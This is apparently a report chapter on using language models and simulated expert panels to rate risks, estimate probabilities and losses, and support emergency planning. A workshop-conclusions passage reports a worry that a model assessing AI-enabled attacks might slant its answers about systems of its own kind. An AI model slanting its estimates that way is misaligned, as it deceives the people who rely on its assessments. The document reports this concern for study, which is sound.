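In all these comparisons, a model's rating can differ from the experts' without being wrong. In the supplier study, the standard deviation of people's scores was 2.44, larger than the gap of 1.66 between people and models. Many participants must therefore have been further from their group's average than the models were.

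Averaging the experts' scores partly cancels their errors if some score too high and others too low, but not if they all err in the same direction. Security staff may expect blame for a missed breach but not for an unnecessary check, which would push all their scores up. The models' low scores might then be closer to the truth than the experts' scores, and the study couldn't show this. Pinto and colleagues would need to score real suppliers in advance and follow them for several years to see which ones suffered breaches. This would be slow but possible, because breaches are far more common than explosions at battery sites.

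For now, the level of agreement among experts at least provides a useful standard for judging a model. Di Pumpo and colleagues measured it with Gwet's coefficient, which was 0.62 overall and ranged from 0.51 to 0.81 between pairs of experts. It would be unreasonable to expect a model to agree with one of these experts more closely than the other experts do. Di Pumpo and colleagues therefore treat the experts' scores as a benchmark rather than as the truth, and add that even full agreement among the experts would not make those scores objectively correct.

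*K-Bench* (2026), a test built around high-risk mental health conversations, compares a model judge's exact agreement with clinicians on the severity of risk to the clinicians' agreement with one another. However, the model is compared with the clinicians' final consensus, while the clinicians are compared individually. A consensus usually contains fewer individual slips and is therefore easier to match, so a model could show higher agreement without being better than a typical clinician.

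Comparing whole panels is fairer. Lorenz and Fritz used simulated experts to repeat a study of malware risk. The GPT-5.1 panel's probabilities were closer to one human panel's than the two human panels' were to each other. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked the tasks in the same order but gave higher probabilities, so its answers to that study's questions were off in the opposite direction from the supplier scores.

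Despite this objection, the gap between a model's ratings and experts' ratings still matters. If the council chose its cut-off of 7 with engineers' scores in mind, replacing the engineer with Model A would change what gets fixed, regardless of which of them is right about the smoke. The council would need to reset the cut-off or have the engineer score the risks near it.

### New chemicals, pathogens and invasive species

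Experts can be expected to disagree when data are scarce, as they are for many chemicals. *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* describes a case study in which toxicologists used mainly ChatGPT to help set a permitted daily exposure for acetyl tributyl citrate, a substance that makes plastics flexible. A permitted daily exposure is the amount a person could take in every day without expected harm. Toxicologists usually calculate it by dividing a dose that did no harm in an animal study by several safety factors. Two toxicologists may have good reasons for choosing different factors, and if one uses 10 where the other uses 5, their limits will differ twofold.

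ChatGPT's answers varied too. The paper attributes this partly to randomness in the model and partly to the difficulty of the task, on which experts can reach different but defensible conclusions. Those causes need separating, because two toxicologists who disagree can usually point to the study or factor that divides them, while there may be no such reason when a model gives different limits in response to identical requests. Repeating the request several times would reveal this variation.

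Researchers can also score a model against recorded findings instead of experts' opinions, but there may be very few findings to use. For *ToxPipe*, a project that applies AI to toxicology data, researchers asked a model about 20 chemicals and 15 types of harm in people. They could evaluate only 57 of the 300 answers, because the other combinations had no known association. For rarer kinds of harm in rats, they could evaluate 12 out of 320. A missing record doesn't mean a chemical is safe, so the researchers could not mark the remaining answers wrong. A model might do well on the 57 and still be unreliable on the others, which are closer to what a company with a new chemical would ask.

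Experts' scores for emerging pathogens may be influenced by hindsight, as their weights for the SpillOver virus ranking were, and a model that matched their scores exactly would reproduce this flaw. With invasive species, an insect that has just reached a new country may have a long record at home. A model and an entomologist could agree about that record and still both be wrong about how the insect will behave without its usual predators.

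A fixed scoring scheme would not make up for the missing data. Under Unal and Celiktas's instruction to choose the more severe category when in doubt, any chemical with no data on most factors would score high on nearly all of them. That might be a sensible precaution, but it would not help a regulator decide which untested chemical to test first.

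## Panels of simulated experts that estimate probabilities and losses

A council can use scores from 0 to 10 to decide which risk to look at first, but an event tree requires probabilities. An estimate of annual loss also requires quantities, such as the number of fires a year and the damage from each. Eliciting these numbers from human experts takes months, so several research teams have tried panels of simulated experts instead.

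### How an automated Delphi runs

Lorenz and Fritz gave every role in a Delphi study to a language model, including the facilitator's, and left people only the task of specifying the problem. Suppose the safety officer at the battery site wants to know how likely the sprinklers are to fail in a fire involving the new cells. The procedure would run as follows, with invented answers:

1. The officer puts together an evidence package: an exact definition of "fail", the sprinkler tests, and descriptions of the cells and the site.
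2. The officer writes five personas, each with a job, a background and a usual way of reasoning. Here they might be a cell chemist, a fire investigator, a sprinkler engineer, an insurer and a regulator.
3. The model answers once as each persona, without access to the other answers. Each answer contains a best estimate, a plausible range and written reasons. Four personas give 10%, 15%, 15% and 20%. The chemist gives 60%, because water may not reach cells inside their casing.
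4. The model, now acting as mediator, receives the answers without names and writes a neutral summary. It gives the lowest estimate (10%), the mean (24%) and the highest (60%), with the main arguments for high and low values, but recommends no figure.
5. Each simulated expert reads the summary and revises or confirms its estimate. The panel now gives 12%, 18%, 18%, 20% and 32%.
6. Software combines the final estimates, here by taking the mean, which is 20%. For quantities where one very high answer would dominate, Lorenz and Fritz use the median.

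The chemist's estimate has fallen from 60% to 32%. This change could make the result better or worse, depending on whether the chemist was right about the casing, and no step in the procedure checks that.

Simulated panels are fast. Lorenz and Fritz used one to rerun a ransomware study that had twice asked human experts for 50 estimates each. The rerun took 11 minutes and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 or $76 with Claude Opus 4.1. An officer could rerun the sprinkler question whenever a new test report arrived, using a new panel with no earlier answers to bias it.

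### Predicting how AI agents score on security tests

Lorenz and Fritz checked accuracy on quantities with known answers, using three public benchmarks that record how often AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps) succeed at security tasks. They hid one result at a time and asked five simulated experts to predict it from the remaining results and descriptions of the agents. The errors are in percentage points, and the last column shows the error from guessing the average of the other agents' results.

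| Benchmark | Correlation, GPT-5.1 | Correlation, Claude Opus 4.1 | Error, GPT-5.1 | Error, Claude Opus 4.1 | Error, guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97 | 0.95 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97 | 0.98 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91 | 0.93 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

The BountyBench correlation slightly overstates the panels' accuracy. The benchmark has three types of task, which differ greatly in difficulty for agents. No agent detected more than 12.5% of the flaws, while the best agent repaired 90% of them. Guessing the average for each type is enough to give a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type, the panels' correlation averaged 0.71.

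When Lorenz and Fritz withheld the names of the agents and the benchmark, leaving only the numbers, the correlation within task types fell to 0.30 on BountyBench, −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. Guessing near the average of the remaining scores produces a negative correlation here, because hiding the best agent's score lowers that average, so the guess is lowest when the true answer is highest.

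The drop is good evidence that the panels use the information they receive. It also shows that most of their skill came from names, which made far more difference than descriptions of the benchmark. In one answer, a simulated expert placed an agent at around 30% because its underlying model was probably weaker than one that scored 38% and clearly stronger than one that scored 22.5%. That reasoning requires knowing the models' reputations. A new battery cell has no reputation, so the officer's question is closer to the anonymous version of the test, unless the evidence package describes the cell well enough to compensate for the missing reputation.

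Memorised scores explain little of the panels' accuracy. When Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to recall Cybench results without any context, errors averaged 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Claude Opus 4.1, about four and three times the panels' errors.

These tests used one round of answers and no mediator, so the high correlations support averaging five answers from a good model but do not show whether the summary and revision help. The panels' best estimates were much better than their ranges. When a panel predicted a success rate of about 40%, the agents succeeded about 40% of the time, with typical gaps of 1.6 to 4.1 points across predictions. The stated ranges contained the true value only 39 to 80% of the time.

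### Two human panels that disagreed about malware

For questions without known answers, Lorenz and Fritz reproduced three studies of human experts. In the smallest, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely a criminal group would be to succeed in creating malware with help from a language model. The experts estimated this probability for each of five security puzzles, assuming that the puzzle was the hardest the model could solve. They had 15 minutes per puzzle, including discussion, and all started from a 25% probability of success for a group without such help.

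Nine experts attended in two groups, and seven answered every question. At least one group therefore had at most four members, so one person could change its average a lot. Murray and colleagues later discarded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question.

The two human panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 came within 5.0 points of the panel with the higher estimates, and Claude Opus 4.1 was 12.8 points above that panel. GPT-5.1 was therefore at least 11.6 points away from the other panel (16.6 − 5.0), and would have seemed much less like a human expert if compared only with that panel.

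Some of the agreement also came from the question itself, which supplied a starting figure. On the easiest puzzle, all four panels started at 25% and gave estimates between 27% and 34%. On the hardest, their estimates ranged from 38% to 82%. The panels agreed when they stayed close to the supplied figure and diverged as they moved away from it, which is where estimates for a novel threat would fall.

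On one puzzle, both models gave estimates between 51% and 61%, while the human panels gave estimates between 30% and 39%. The human experts had noticed that people took a long time to solve the puzzle relative to its technical difficulty, and Lorenz and Fritz suggest that this may explain the models' higher estimates. A simulated specialist may accept a misleading measure of difficulty that a human specialist can spot.

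### A ransomware scenario with nine human experts

A larger set of human estimates comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of different kinds of cyberattack, each of which estimates the annual loss and how much AI would add to it. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, nine human experts estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, discussed their answers in a workshop led by superforecasters, and then revised them.

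Lorenz and Fritz put the same questions to panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the ambiguous ransom question, four of the five simulated experts on each panel started from $165,000 instead of the intended $550,000. The fifth expert on each panel read the question correctly, so what happened to that expert is a useful test of the mediator.

One expert on the Claude panel first estimated $575,000. The mediator then reported a lowest estimate of $170,000, a mean of $254,000 and a highest of $575,000, and noted that one expert was notably higher than the others. The expert cut its estimate to $275,000, saying that it was an outlier and should moderate. The corresponding expert on the GPT-5.1 panel kept its estimate and correctly suspected that the others were mixing the size of a ransom with the chance that it would be paid.

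In a Delphi study, circulating the experts' reasons is supposed to protect a minority with a good argument. This failed on the Claude panel because the other experts' written reasons did not include the $165,000 figure or its calculation. The calculation appeared only in the model's intermediate reasoning, which the mediator did not summarise.

Rewording the question removed most of the difference between the panels' ransom estimates, but the panels also disagreed about how many attacks there would be. The table gives their median estimates for the most capable AI. The bottom row is the product of the two rows above it.

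| | Without AI help | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 27 | 175 | 30 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 310 | 900 | 400 |
| **Attempts per year** | **2,000** | **8,370** | **157,500** | **12,000** |

GPT-5.1's total is 30% below the human experts' total, and Claude's is 13 times as high. Someone who read only the explanations could not have told which panel gave which number, because both simulated panels listed the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated criminal market, equally often. Yet GPT-5.1 multiplied the number of attackers by about 3, and Claude by about 18.

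### Sea level in 2050 and 2300

The remaining human study is the 2019 assessment of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. Twenty-two specialists took part, and Lorenz and Fritz had usable records from 14 of them. The simulated experts included a specialist in Greenland's glaciers, an Antarctic geophysicist and a researcher who reconstructs ancient sea levels. For each ice sheet, date and level of warming, they gave a median and a range meant to contain the true value 90% of the time.

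For 2050 under high warming, the human experts' median was 120 millimetres, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 both gave about 65. Lorenz and Fritz write that the simulated panels track the human medians in the near term and diverge later. This is fair in absolute terms, since the 55-millimetre gap in 2050 is small beside GPT-5.1's median of 1,178 millimetres for 2300. But at 2050, the earliest date, the models' medians were already just over half the human figure, a difference that would matter to an engineer designing a sea wall for that year. By 2300, GPT-5.1's median was still about half the human figure while Claude's had closed the gap, and the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

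The 2019 estimates may have been in the models' training data, but the models can't simply have repeated them, because their own estimates differ too much from them. It will be some time before anyone can check which estimates for 2050 are right.

Lorenz and Fritz also used this study to show how little effort a panel needs to update an old assessment. They added a few years of measurements taken after 2018, in which each ice sheet's contribution had departed from its earlier trend by only 0.1 or 0.2 millimetres, less than the measurement uncertainty. GPT-5.1's medians then fell by 11 to 28%, and its estimate for 2300 under high warming dropped from 1,178 to 941 millimetres.

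A small reduction would have been reasonable because the ice had not sped up, but a few years of roughly unchanged behaviour are weak evidence for cutting a projection for 2300 by 237 millimetres. Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that the size of the change is right. An officer who reruns a panel after every new report may get estimates that shift more than the new evidence justifies.

### SaferAI's nine risk models

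Murray and colleagues needed thousands of estimates for their nine risk models, but only nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. They therefore used human experts for one scenario and relied on Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering as five expert personas, for the other eight. They ran a single round because a second had not noticeably improved the estimates in early trials.

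Only the ransomware scenario has both a human and a simulated panel. In that scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower.

The close match on probabilities is less impressive than it looks, because a probability can't exceed 100%. If an attack step already succeeds 60% of the time, AI can add at most 40 percentage points, so two assessors' estimates can't differ by much. Estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers have no such limit. They also affect the total more, because the risk model multiplies them. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the loss per attack were all 70% lower than the experts' figures, the total would be 37 times lower (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027), even with identical probabilities.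 Murray and colleagues report that the human experts expected much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times larger.

The human experts' total risk estimate rose with each increase in AI capability, but the simulated experts' total sometimes fell. It should never have fallen, because the instructions said that an AI able to solve a hard task could also solve all the easier ones. Murray and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that the model may have judged tasks by their relevance to the attack, or that their own ranking of the tasks may have been wrong. The human experts also saw all the tasks together, which makes it easier to keep answers in order. Some human experts also had lapses, with one giving a figure a third of the supplied baseline and another giving the same answer at every level.

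In two of the nine scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large firms, the simulated experts' answers imply that the AI of late 2025 made attacks less harmful than no AI at all. Part of this was an argument, since they wrote that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. The rest came from the width of their ranges. Murray and colleagues turn each expert's answers about a quantity into a distribution with this mean:

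mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

An overconfident range can lower the expected loss as well as mislead the reader about uncertainty. Suppose the baseline for the loss per attack runs from $1 million to $20 million, with $2 million most likely and a mean of $4.8 million. If a simulated expert keeps $2 million as the most likely loss but narrows the range to between $1 million and $3 million, the mean drops to $2 million. These figures are invented, but Murray and colleagues describe the same effect in the simulated experts, which often replaced a wide, lopsided baseline range with a narrow, symmetrical one.

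The summary of the study describes the simulated experts as less uncertain than the human ones, especially at high AI capability. The detailed results show that this gap widened because the human experts left more room for extreme losses as capability rose, which is sensible because nobody has yet seen criminals use such systems. The simulated experts' uncertainty did not rise in the same way. It was similar at every capability level, with no clear pattern, and was lowest for current AI.

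One cybersecurity expert checked all of the simulated experts' estimates of AI's effect for implausible values. Such a check can catch an absurd number, but it is much less likely to catch a few hundred estimates that are all somewhat too low, because each looks reasonable by itself. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their totals may be systematically too low and advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

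### Opposite errors against the same nine experts

Both research teams compared their simulated panels with the same nine human experts, which makes their results comparable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave lower quantities than the experts. GPT-5.1's estimates were close to the experts' for the number of attackers and somewhat lower for attempts. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates were far higher than the experts' for both. The two Claude models, released within months of each other by the same company, therefore differed from the experts in opposite directions on the same scenario.

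Simulated panels therefore can't be corrected with a simple rule. Doubling every quantity, which might seem safe from the SaferAI results alone, would increase the error with Claude Opus 4.1. The studies differed in procedure as well as model. Murray and colleagues led their simulated experts through a fixed sequence of reasoning steps in one round, while Lorenz and Fritz used two rounds and a mediator. Nobody has tested which of these differences reversed the error.

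The studies agree mainly that simulated experts match people better on probabilities than on quantities, but they do not confirm this independently. Mario Fritz co-wrote both, Lorenz and Fritz adapted their personas from the SaferAI study, and both comparisons depend on one group of nine volunteers. The malware workshop also came from SaferAI. A different group of experts could give different results, as the 16.6-point difference between the two malware panels suggests.

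### Why five personas are not five experts

The simulated fire investigator and chemist are based on the same training data, whereas a real investigator and a real chemist would have learned from different sources. The persona changes which parts of the data the model draws on and how it phrases the answer, but if the data contain a mistake about sprinklers, all five personas can repeat it.

Lorenz and Fritz measured how much the personas affected the estimates in the ransomware study. In the first round, estimates from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question, while estimates from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. A reader who saw only one model's panel would see its personas nearly agree and miss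 the larger disagreement between models. In the malware study, replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecaster" personas changed the estimates by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.1.

Shared errors undermine the usual reason for having a panel, which is that independent mistakes partly cancel. If one expert's typical error is s, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r, the typical error of the average of k experts is:

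s × √((1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k)

The table applies this to invented panels whose members are each typically wrong by 20 percentage points.

| | Independent errors (r = 0) | Mostly shared errors (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical spread within the panel | 20 | 9 |
| Typical error of the average, 5 experts | 9 | 18 |
| Typical error of the average, 100 experts | 2 | 18 |

When simulated experts share most of their errors, their estimates look more than twice as close together as they would if the errors were independent, and the panel's average is twice as wrong. Adding personas costs only a few cents each but barely improves the average. For a question with no known answer, nobody knows how correlated the experts' errors are, and a narrow spread in their estimates does not show that the correlation is low.

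Human panels have this problem too, since experts read the same journals and shift towards the group. But in the ransomware study, the human experts shifted less than the Claude panel did. The measure of spread that Lorenz and Fritz used fell between rounds from 0.73 to 0.55 for the human panel and from 0.49 to 0.19 for the Claude panel. GPT-5.1's panel started with little disagreement and went from 0.10 to 0.08. The simulated experts mentioned the panel's average or feedback in about half of their written reasons, and the human experts did so in fewer than 1% of theirs.

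Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of first-round estimates and the disagreement between different models, rather than by the final spread. The safety officer could run the sprinkler question on two or three models from different companies, keep each panel's first answers, and report the panels separately. If one panel gives 20% and another 55%, the council should see both figures, because a combined estimate of 37% with a narrow range would hide the disagreement, which is the most informative result.

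Even models from different companies can make the same mistake, though, as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 did on the ransom question.

### How a workshop of risk modellers judged the method

Jackson and colleagues brought together 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, and published their conclusions in 2026. Some participants were concerned that simulated experts are new and have little empirical support. Participants also strongly wanted to find out whether simulated experts work, because people who understand both AI and a field such as biosecurity are scarce and expensive. They found the high correlations in recent studies promising.

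Jackson and colleagues say that simulated experts can produce coherent and plausible estimates, but that nobody has yet shown the estimates to be accurate in absolute terms. Three of them, Murray, Papadatos and Kryś, also worked on the SaferAI risk models, so this fairly cautious view comes partly from the method's own developers.

Jackson and colleagues warn that a language model estimating how much AI helps attackers is assessing systems of its own kind, and that a more capable model might recognise this and slant its answers. This objection applies only when AI is itself the danger, so it doesn't affect a panel on battery fires. They also worry that policymakers may trust human experts more than a simulated panel on either subject, even if the panel's record is as good. A council that refused a site because of estimates from five simulated experts, for example, might find the decision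 hard to defend to the company. Partly for this reason, Jackson and colleagues suggest combining simulated estimates with human oversight.

One proposal for research on simulated experts is to compare different models first, and prompts and tasks second. The ransomware results support that order. Before the mediator's summary, changing the model moved the estimates about twice as far as changing the persona did, and after the summary it moved them about nine times as far. The panels that researchers compared with human experts ran on models from 2025, so the models a planner would use now may err by a different amount or even in a different direction.

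## Use in planning and preparedness

Around the time Hurricane Isaias struck the Gulf Coast in October 2026, a county emergency manager in Alabama asked a chatbot to help him persuade local officials and partners to take the danger seriously. He then published a graphic showing where a "sting jet" of high winds might threaten the coast, but the graphic was meteorologically wrong. Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety, heard the story from a meteorologist and told it to Grist, an environmental news site. The second-hand account leaves out which chatbot he used and whether anyone acted on the graphic.

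The request was the first chance to prevent the error. Myers says the chatbot "did what he wanted it to do", which was to draw attention to a risk. Asking whether the storm could produce such winds in that county at all would have allowed the chatbot to answer "no".

The emergency manager could also have questioned the result. Meteorologists mostly use "sting jet" for a narrow stream of violent wind in some storms outside the tropics, so its appearance on a hurricane graphic was a reason for doubt. But someone who knew that would have been less likely to publish the graphic. Calling a forecaster before publication was the most promising check, since a meteorologist recognised the problem once the graphic was public.

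A ban on chatbots might not have helped. Most emergency management agencies don't permit staff to use generative AI, according to Grist, but experts believe many staff use it anyway. A ban can even make checking less likely, because staff who break it have a reason not to show colleagues how they made a graphic.

Two other American agencies published faulty maps in 2026. In January, a National Weather Service office posted a wind forecast for Idaho that included the invented towns of "Orangeotild" and "Whata Bod". Mellen reports in *Whata Bod* that the agency confirmed it had used AI for the base map. In May, DeKalb County in Georgia issued a map of suspected arson fires with roads in the wrong places. Officials would not confirm whether AI had produced it, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Is it AI?* (2026). The county's own mapping team became involved only after the newspaper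 asked about the errors. These cases became news because the maps were wrong, so they don't show how often such errors happen.

### Official and unofficial use

Sarah Miller, a professor of emergency management, told Grist that "official adoption is pretty low, but people are unofficially using it," through personal or free accounts. Other experts agree, but these are impressions rather than counts. Cost may be one reason for the low official adoption. *Investigating the Role of AI in Emergency Management* (Foubert, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes commercial products as extremely costly for a profession short of staff and money.

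*AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, a RAND market survey (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), found 1,179 AI products from 717 companies that could support emergency management in the United States. About 53% served disaster response, 36% recovery and only 12% preparedness, which includes planning. Not all the products use language models, and more than 40% were general tools with no features specific to emergencies.

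Jensen and colleagues conclude that most state and local emergency offices are still at the earliest stages of adoption. Utilities, charities and public health agencies seem to be further along, but mainly in administration and communication. The RAND study did not observe which products agencies were using or how well they worked. Its list of questions that still need research includes whether language models can effectively support emergency management.

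Emergency managers seem more interested in using AI during a disaster than for hazard assessment. At workshops held by the Aspen Institute's Aspen Digital programme, they identified 40 possible uses of AI. The news site StateScoop reports that demand was strongest for keeping track of events, coordinating operations and informing the public. An earlier case study based on workshops, *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), found that most practitioners were cautious, partly because they could not see how the systems reached their answers.

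Unofficial use also makes later review difficult. If a planner pastes a model's answer from a personal account into a county plan, the county may have no record of which model was used, the prompt or the date. A colleague who doubts the hazard section can't tell which sentences came from the model or whether anybody checked them.

### Drafting plans and warnings

EM1, a company that makes AI software for emergency managers, has contracts with around a hundred government agencies and school districts. Grist reports that these customers use the software only to work on plans and internal preparations, not to automate weather alerts. This is good evidence that agencies are drafting plans with AI, but it doesn't show whether the plans improved.

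A model can limit invented content by leaving blanks for missing details, as a demonstration of EM1's model shows. During a flood on the San Juan River, a county in New Mexico had told residents to evacuate without saying who was sending the alert, where the flooding was or who had to leave. In the demonstration, the model rewrote the message in a few seconds. It added the county's name and advice not to walk or drive through floodwater, and left bracketed blanks for the flood's location, the evacuation area and the source of updates.

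Those blanks are useful because they show the emergency manager which facts are missing, whereas the Alabama graphic presented a finished answer. The safety officer at the battery site could ask for similar blanks in the council's emergency plan. The model could draft the instructions for closing the school's windows but leave a blank for how far gas from the new cells can travel, which the officer would fill in from a test report. If no test has measured that distance, the blank should stay in the plan until one does.

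EM1's executives say their model already writes alerts better than almost any human emergency manager. The company ran its tests in-house. Jeannette Sutton of the University at Albany, who judged the New Mexico alert, had supplied research used to train the model. A fairer test would compare how many residents understood each version of an alert and how soon they left. Some people may distrust a message if they know AI wrote it, and easier drafting could lead agencies to send so many alerts that residents stop paying attention.

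Warnings written by people can be poor enough that help from a language model is worthwhile. As heavy rain approached Montecito, California, after a nearby wildfire, officials told people in a "voluntary evacuation zone" to stay alert and be ready to leave, when most should have left immediately. The mudslide that followed killed 23 people.

### A Finnish company's risk register

A risk register is an organisation's running list of its risks, usually with a description, scores, an owner and planned actions for each. In *Improving risk registers with an AI assistant*, Westergård (2025) tested an assistant on the register of Inclus, a Finnish company that makes risk management software. The assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4 (first released in 2023) and a version of Google's Gemini. The assistant could read the register, search a library of internal papers and published reports, and propose changes.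 A person had to accept, edit or reject each proposal.

Staff identified and scored the company's risks twice in the first half of 2025, first without the assistant and then with its help in revising the register. The register went from 58 entries to 35.

| Change | Entries affected | Effect on total |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 30 (into 9) | −21 |
| Removed | 8 | −8 |
| Reworded only | 20 | 0 |
| Added | 6 | +6 |

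The first three rows add up to 58, so every original entry was merged, removed or reworded. Much of this was probably overdue. For example, the old register listed "Reputation risk" and "Negative public perception" separately, and nine entries had no description.

In Westergård's four examples, staff scored each merged risk near the middle of the original scores. That is right for duplicates but understates the risk when the entries describe separate events. If three independent events each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, but a merged entry scored in the middle would still show 10%. Reviewers should therefore check whether the entries describe the same event before accepting a merger.

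Eight staff answered a questionnaire before the change and seven afterwards. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average rating of whether the register was up to date rose from 3.00 to 4.29, and of whether it included all relevant risks from 3.43 to 4.29. Averages rose on all nine questions Westergård reports, and four of the increases were statistically significant. But testing nine questions makes it more likely that at least one increase will appear significant by chance. A common correction for this would require a p-value below about 0.006, and the lowest was 0.016.

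The questionnaire measured only staff opinions about coverage. Staff may find a shorter list more complete because they can read it properly, but they can't rate a hazard that nobody has thought of. The study also had no comparison in which a colleague spent the same time tidying the register by hand, which might have pleased staff just as much.

The question most relevant to novel threats was whether the register allowed for unforeseen risks. Its average score rose only from 2.50 to 2.86, the lowest of the nine final scores, and the change was not significant. When Westergård asked for new risks, the assistant proposed ten, of which three were accepted unchanged, four merged and three discarded. The assistant usually removed entries because they were duplicates or scored low for likelihood and impact. This is sensible for an everyday register, but a novel threat may score low only because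 nobody has seen it happen yet.

The assistant also invented support for its text. It claimed that a European report on cross-border and emerging risks stressed the importance of strong customer relationships, a subject the report doesn't discuss. Westergård and other participants noticed this during review, but they may have missed other false citations. In another exchange, the assistant recommended removing 18 risks, including 10 it had suggested earlier.

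The chief executive said that managing the register during an assessment had taken him two days, compared with minutes using the assistant. Nobody timed either, and it is unclear whether his estimate for the assistant includes checking every merger and citation. Westergård worked at the company, built the assistant and was its main user. He acknowledges the possible bias and says that colleagues who had not developed the tool had the final say on changes.

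### Assessing and criticising forestry security

A language model may be more useful for criticising a risk assessment than for writing one. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, Gültekin, Lilja and colleagues (2025) worked with 12 security and safety specialists on a project to develop autonomous forestry machines. The project's documents were confidential, so the researchers ran Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on local computers. They gave it access to 33 documents, including a completed risk assessment from the railway industry.

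The specialists spent 10 to 15 minutes trying the tool and also judged a full risk assessment it had generated. None rated the assessment as trustworthy. Eight thought parts of it were inaccurate, and the scores for damage and risk level seemed arbitrary. The assessment also linked each threat to a single component, such as a drone or a shuttle, although one attack could affect several connected machines. This is a serious weakness when assessing a new kind of machine, because the dangerous interactions may be the part nobody has seen before.

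Yet ten of the 12 said they would use the tool in their work, and nine saw value in having it assess an existing risk assessment and suggest improvements. A specialist who has already written an assessment can dismiss a mistaken criticism in a few minutes, whereas a mistaken entry in a generated assessment could end up in the final document. Even generic suggestions can help because, as one participant with 30 years' experience said, "you may miss the obvious things as well".

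This fits Siddique's proposal that engineers finish their own list before asking a model to find gaps. But the forestry study measured what specialists thought of the tool, not how many real gaps it found. Three participants expected that checking its output would create extra work, and 11 of the 12 came from the same company. A 2026 model would probably write a better assessment than Llama 2 did, so the specialists' lack of trust is weak evidence about current models. The reason for having a model criticize assessments rather than draft them doesn't depend on the model's age in the same way.

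### Scanning for emerging threats

Planners also use AI to monitor incoming information for signs of danger. In January 2025, the US Energy Department began using a tool from the company Dataminr to report incidents near its nuclear security sites and other locations. FedScoop's *Energy Department offloads some emergency operations to AI* quotes the department's inventory, which describes the tool as working "in place of a large team". The inventory lists the technology only as natural language processing, a category that includes much older methods, so the tool may not use a language model.

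The case is also weaker evidence of job losses than it first appears, because the department may have avoided hiring people rather than removed existing staff. Its inventory describes a team that "would be required" to code and develop the service. Stephen Weymouth, a professor at Georgetown University, interprets this as replacing federal employees who would otherwise have built and staffed a similar system. The inventory included no information on how the department limits the tool's risks.

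Researchers at Texas A&M University are developing a system that uses a language model to sort social media posts by type of event and by whether they contain useful information, such as a request for rescue. According to the university's *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (2026), they have tested it on posts that people had already labelled, but have not deployed it in an active disaster. Sorting is fairly safe as long as staff can open the original post, but they may never read a rescue request that the system labels as unimportant.

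The danger grows when a chatbot interprets information as well as sorting it. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that the report was false and that AI had been involved. According to the Hindustan Times' summary of the investigation, *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, a special operations analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

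The second step may have mattered as much as the first. An analyst can see that an answer on the screen came from a chatbot, but in a standard report the same claim looks like ordinary intelligence work. Readers might reasonably have assumed that someone had already checked it against the manifest. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* reports that military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board by the time officials examined the underlying information.

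That late check did prevent the boarding. For an earlier check, the analyst or a colleague would have had to trace the cargo claim to a specific line in the source material before sending the report. The account relies on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not comment. It is unclear which chatbot the analyst used, what checks the report went through, or whether the analyst knew the chatbot had added its own interpretation.

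### Exercises

Exercises use invented emergencies, so a model's mistake in one won't put anyone in immediate danger. Rob Dale, who runs emergency management in Ingham County, Michigan, told Grist that he had used AI to draft practice alerts but had never needed to send one. He would let a chatbot draft a real alert, as long as he controlled whether it went out. Sutton says that emergency managers in her training sessions often show her good alerts that ChatGPT or Gemini drafted in seconds.

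Using a chatbot to write the response to an emergency scenario, rather than the scenario itself, could weaken training. An experienced manager can spot a bad draft, but a beginner who always starts with a chatbot's alert may get little practice at deciding what an alert should include.

Models could also write the scenarios. Staff at Inclus said that generating risks and scenarios was one of the assistant's main benefits. Westergård expects it to handle scenarios the same way it handles new risks, though his trial did not test this.

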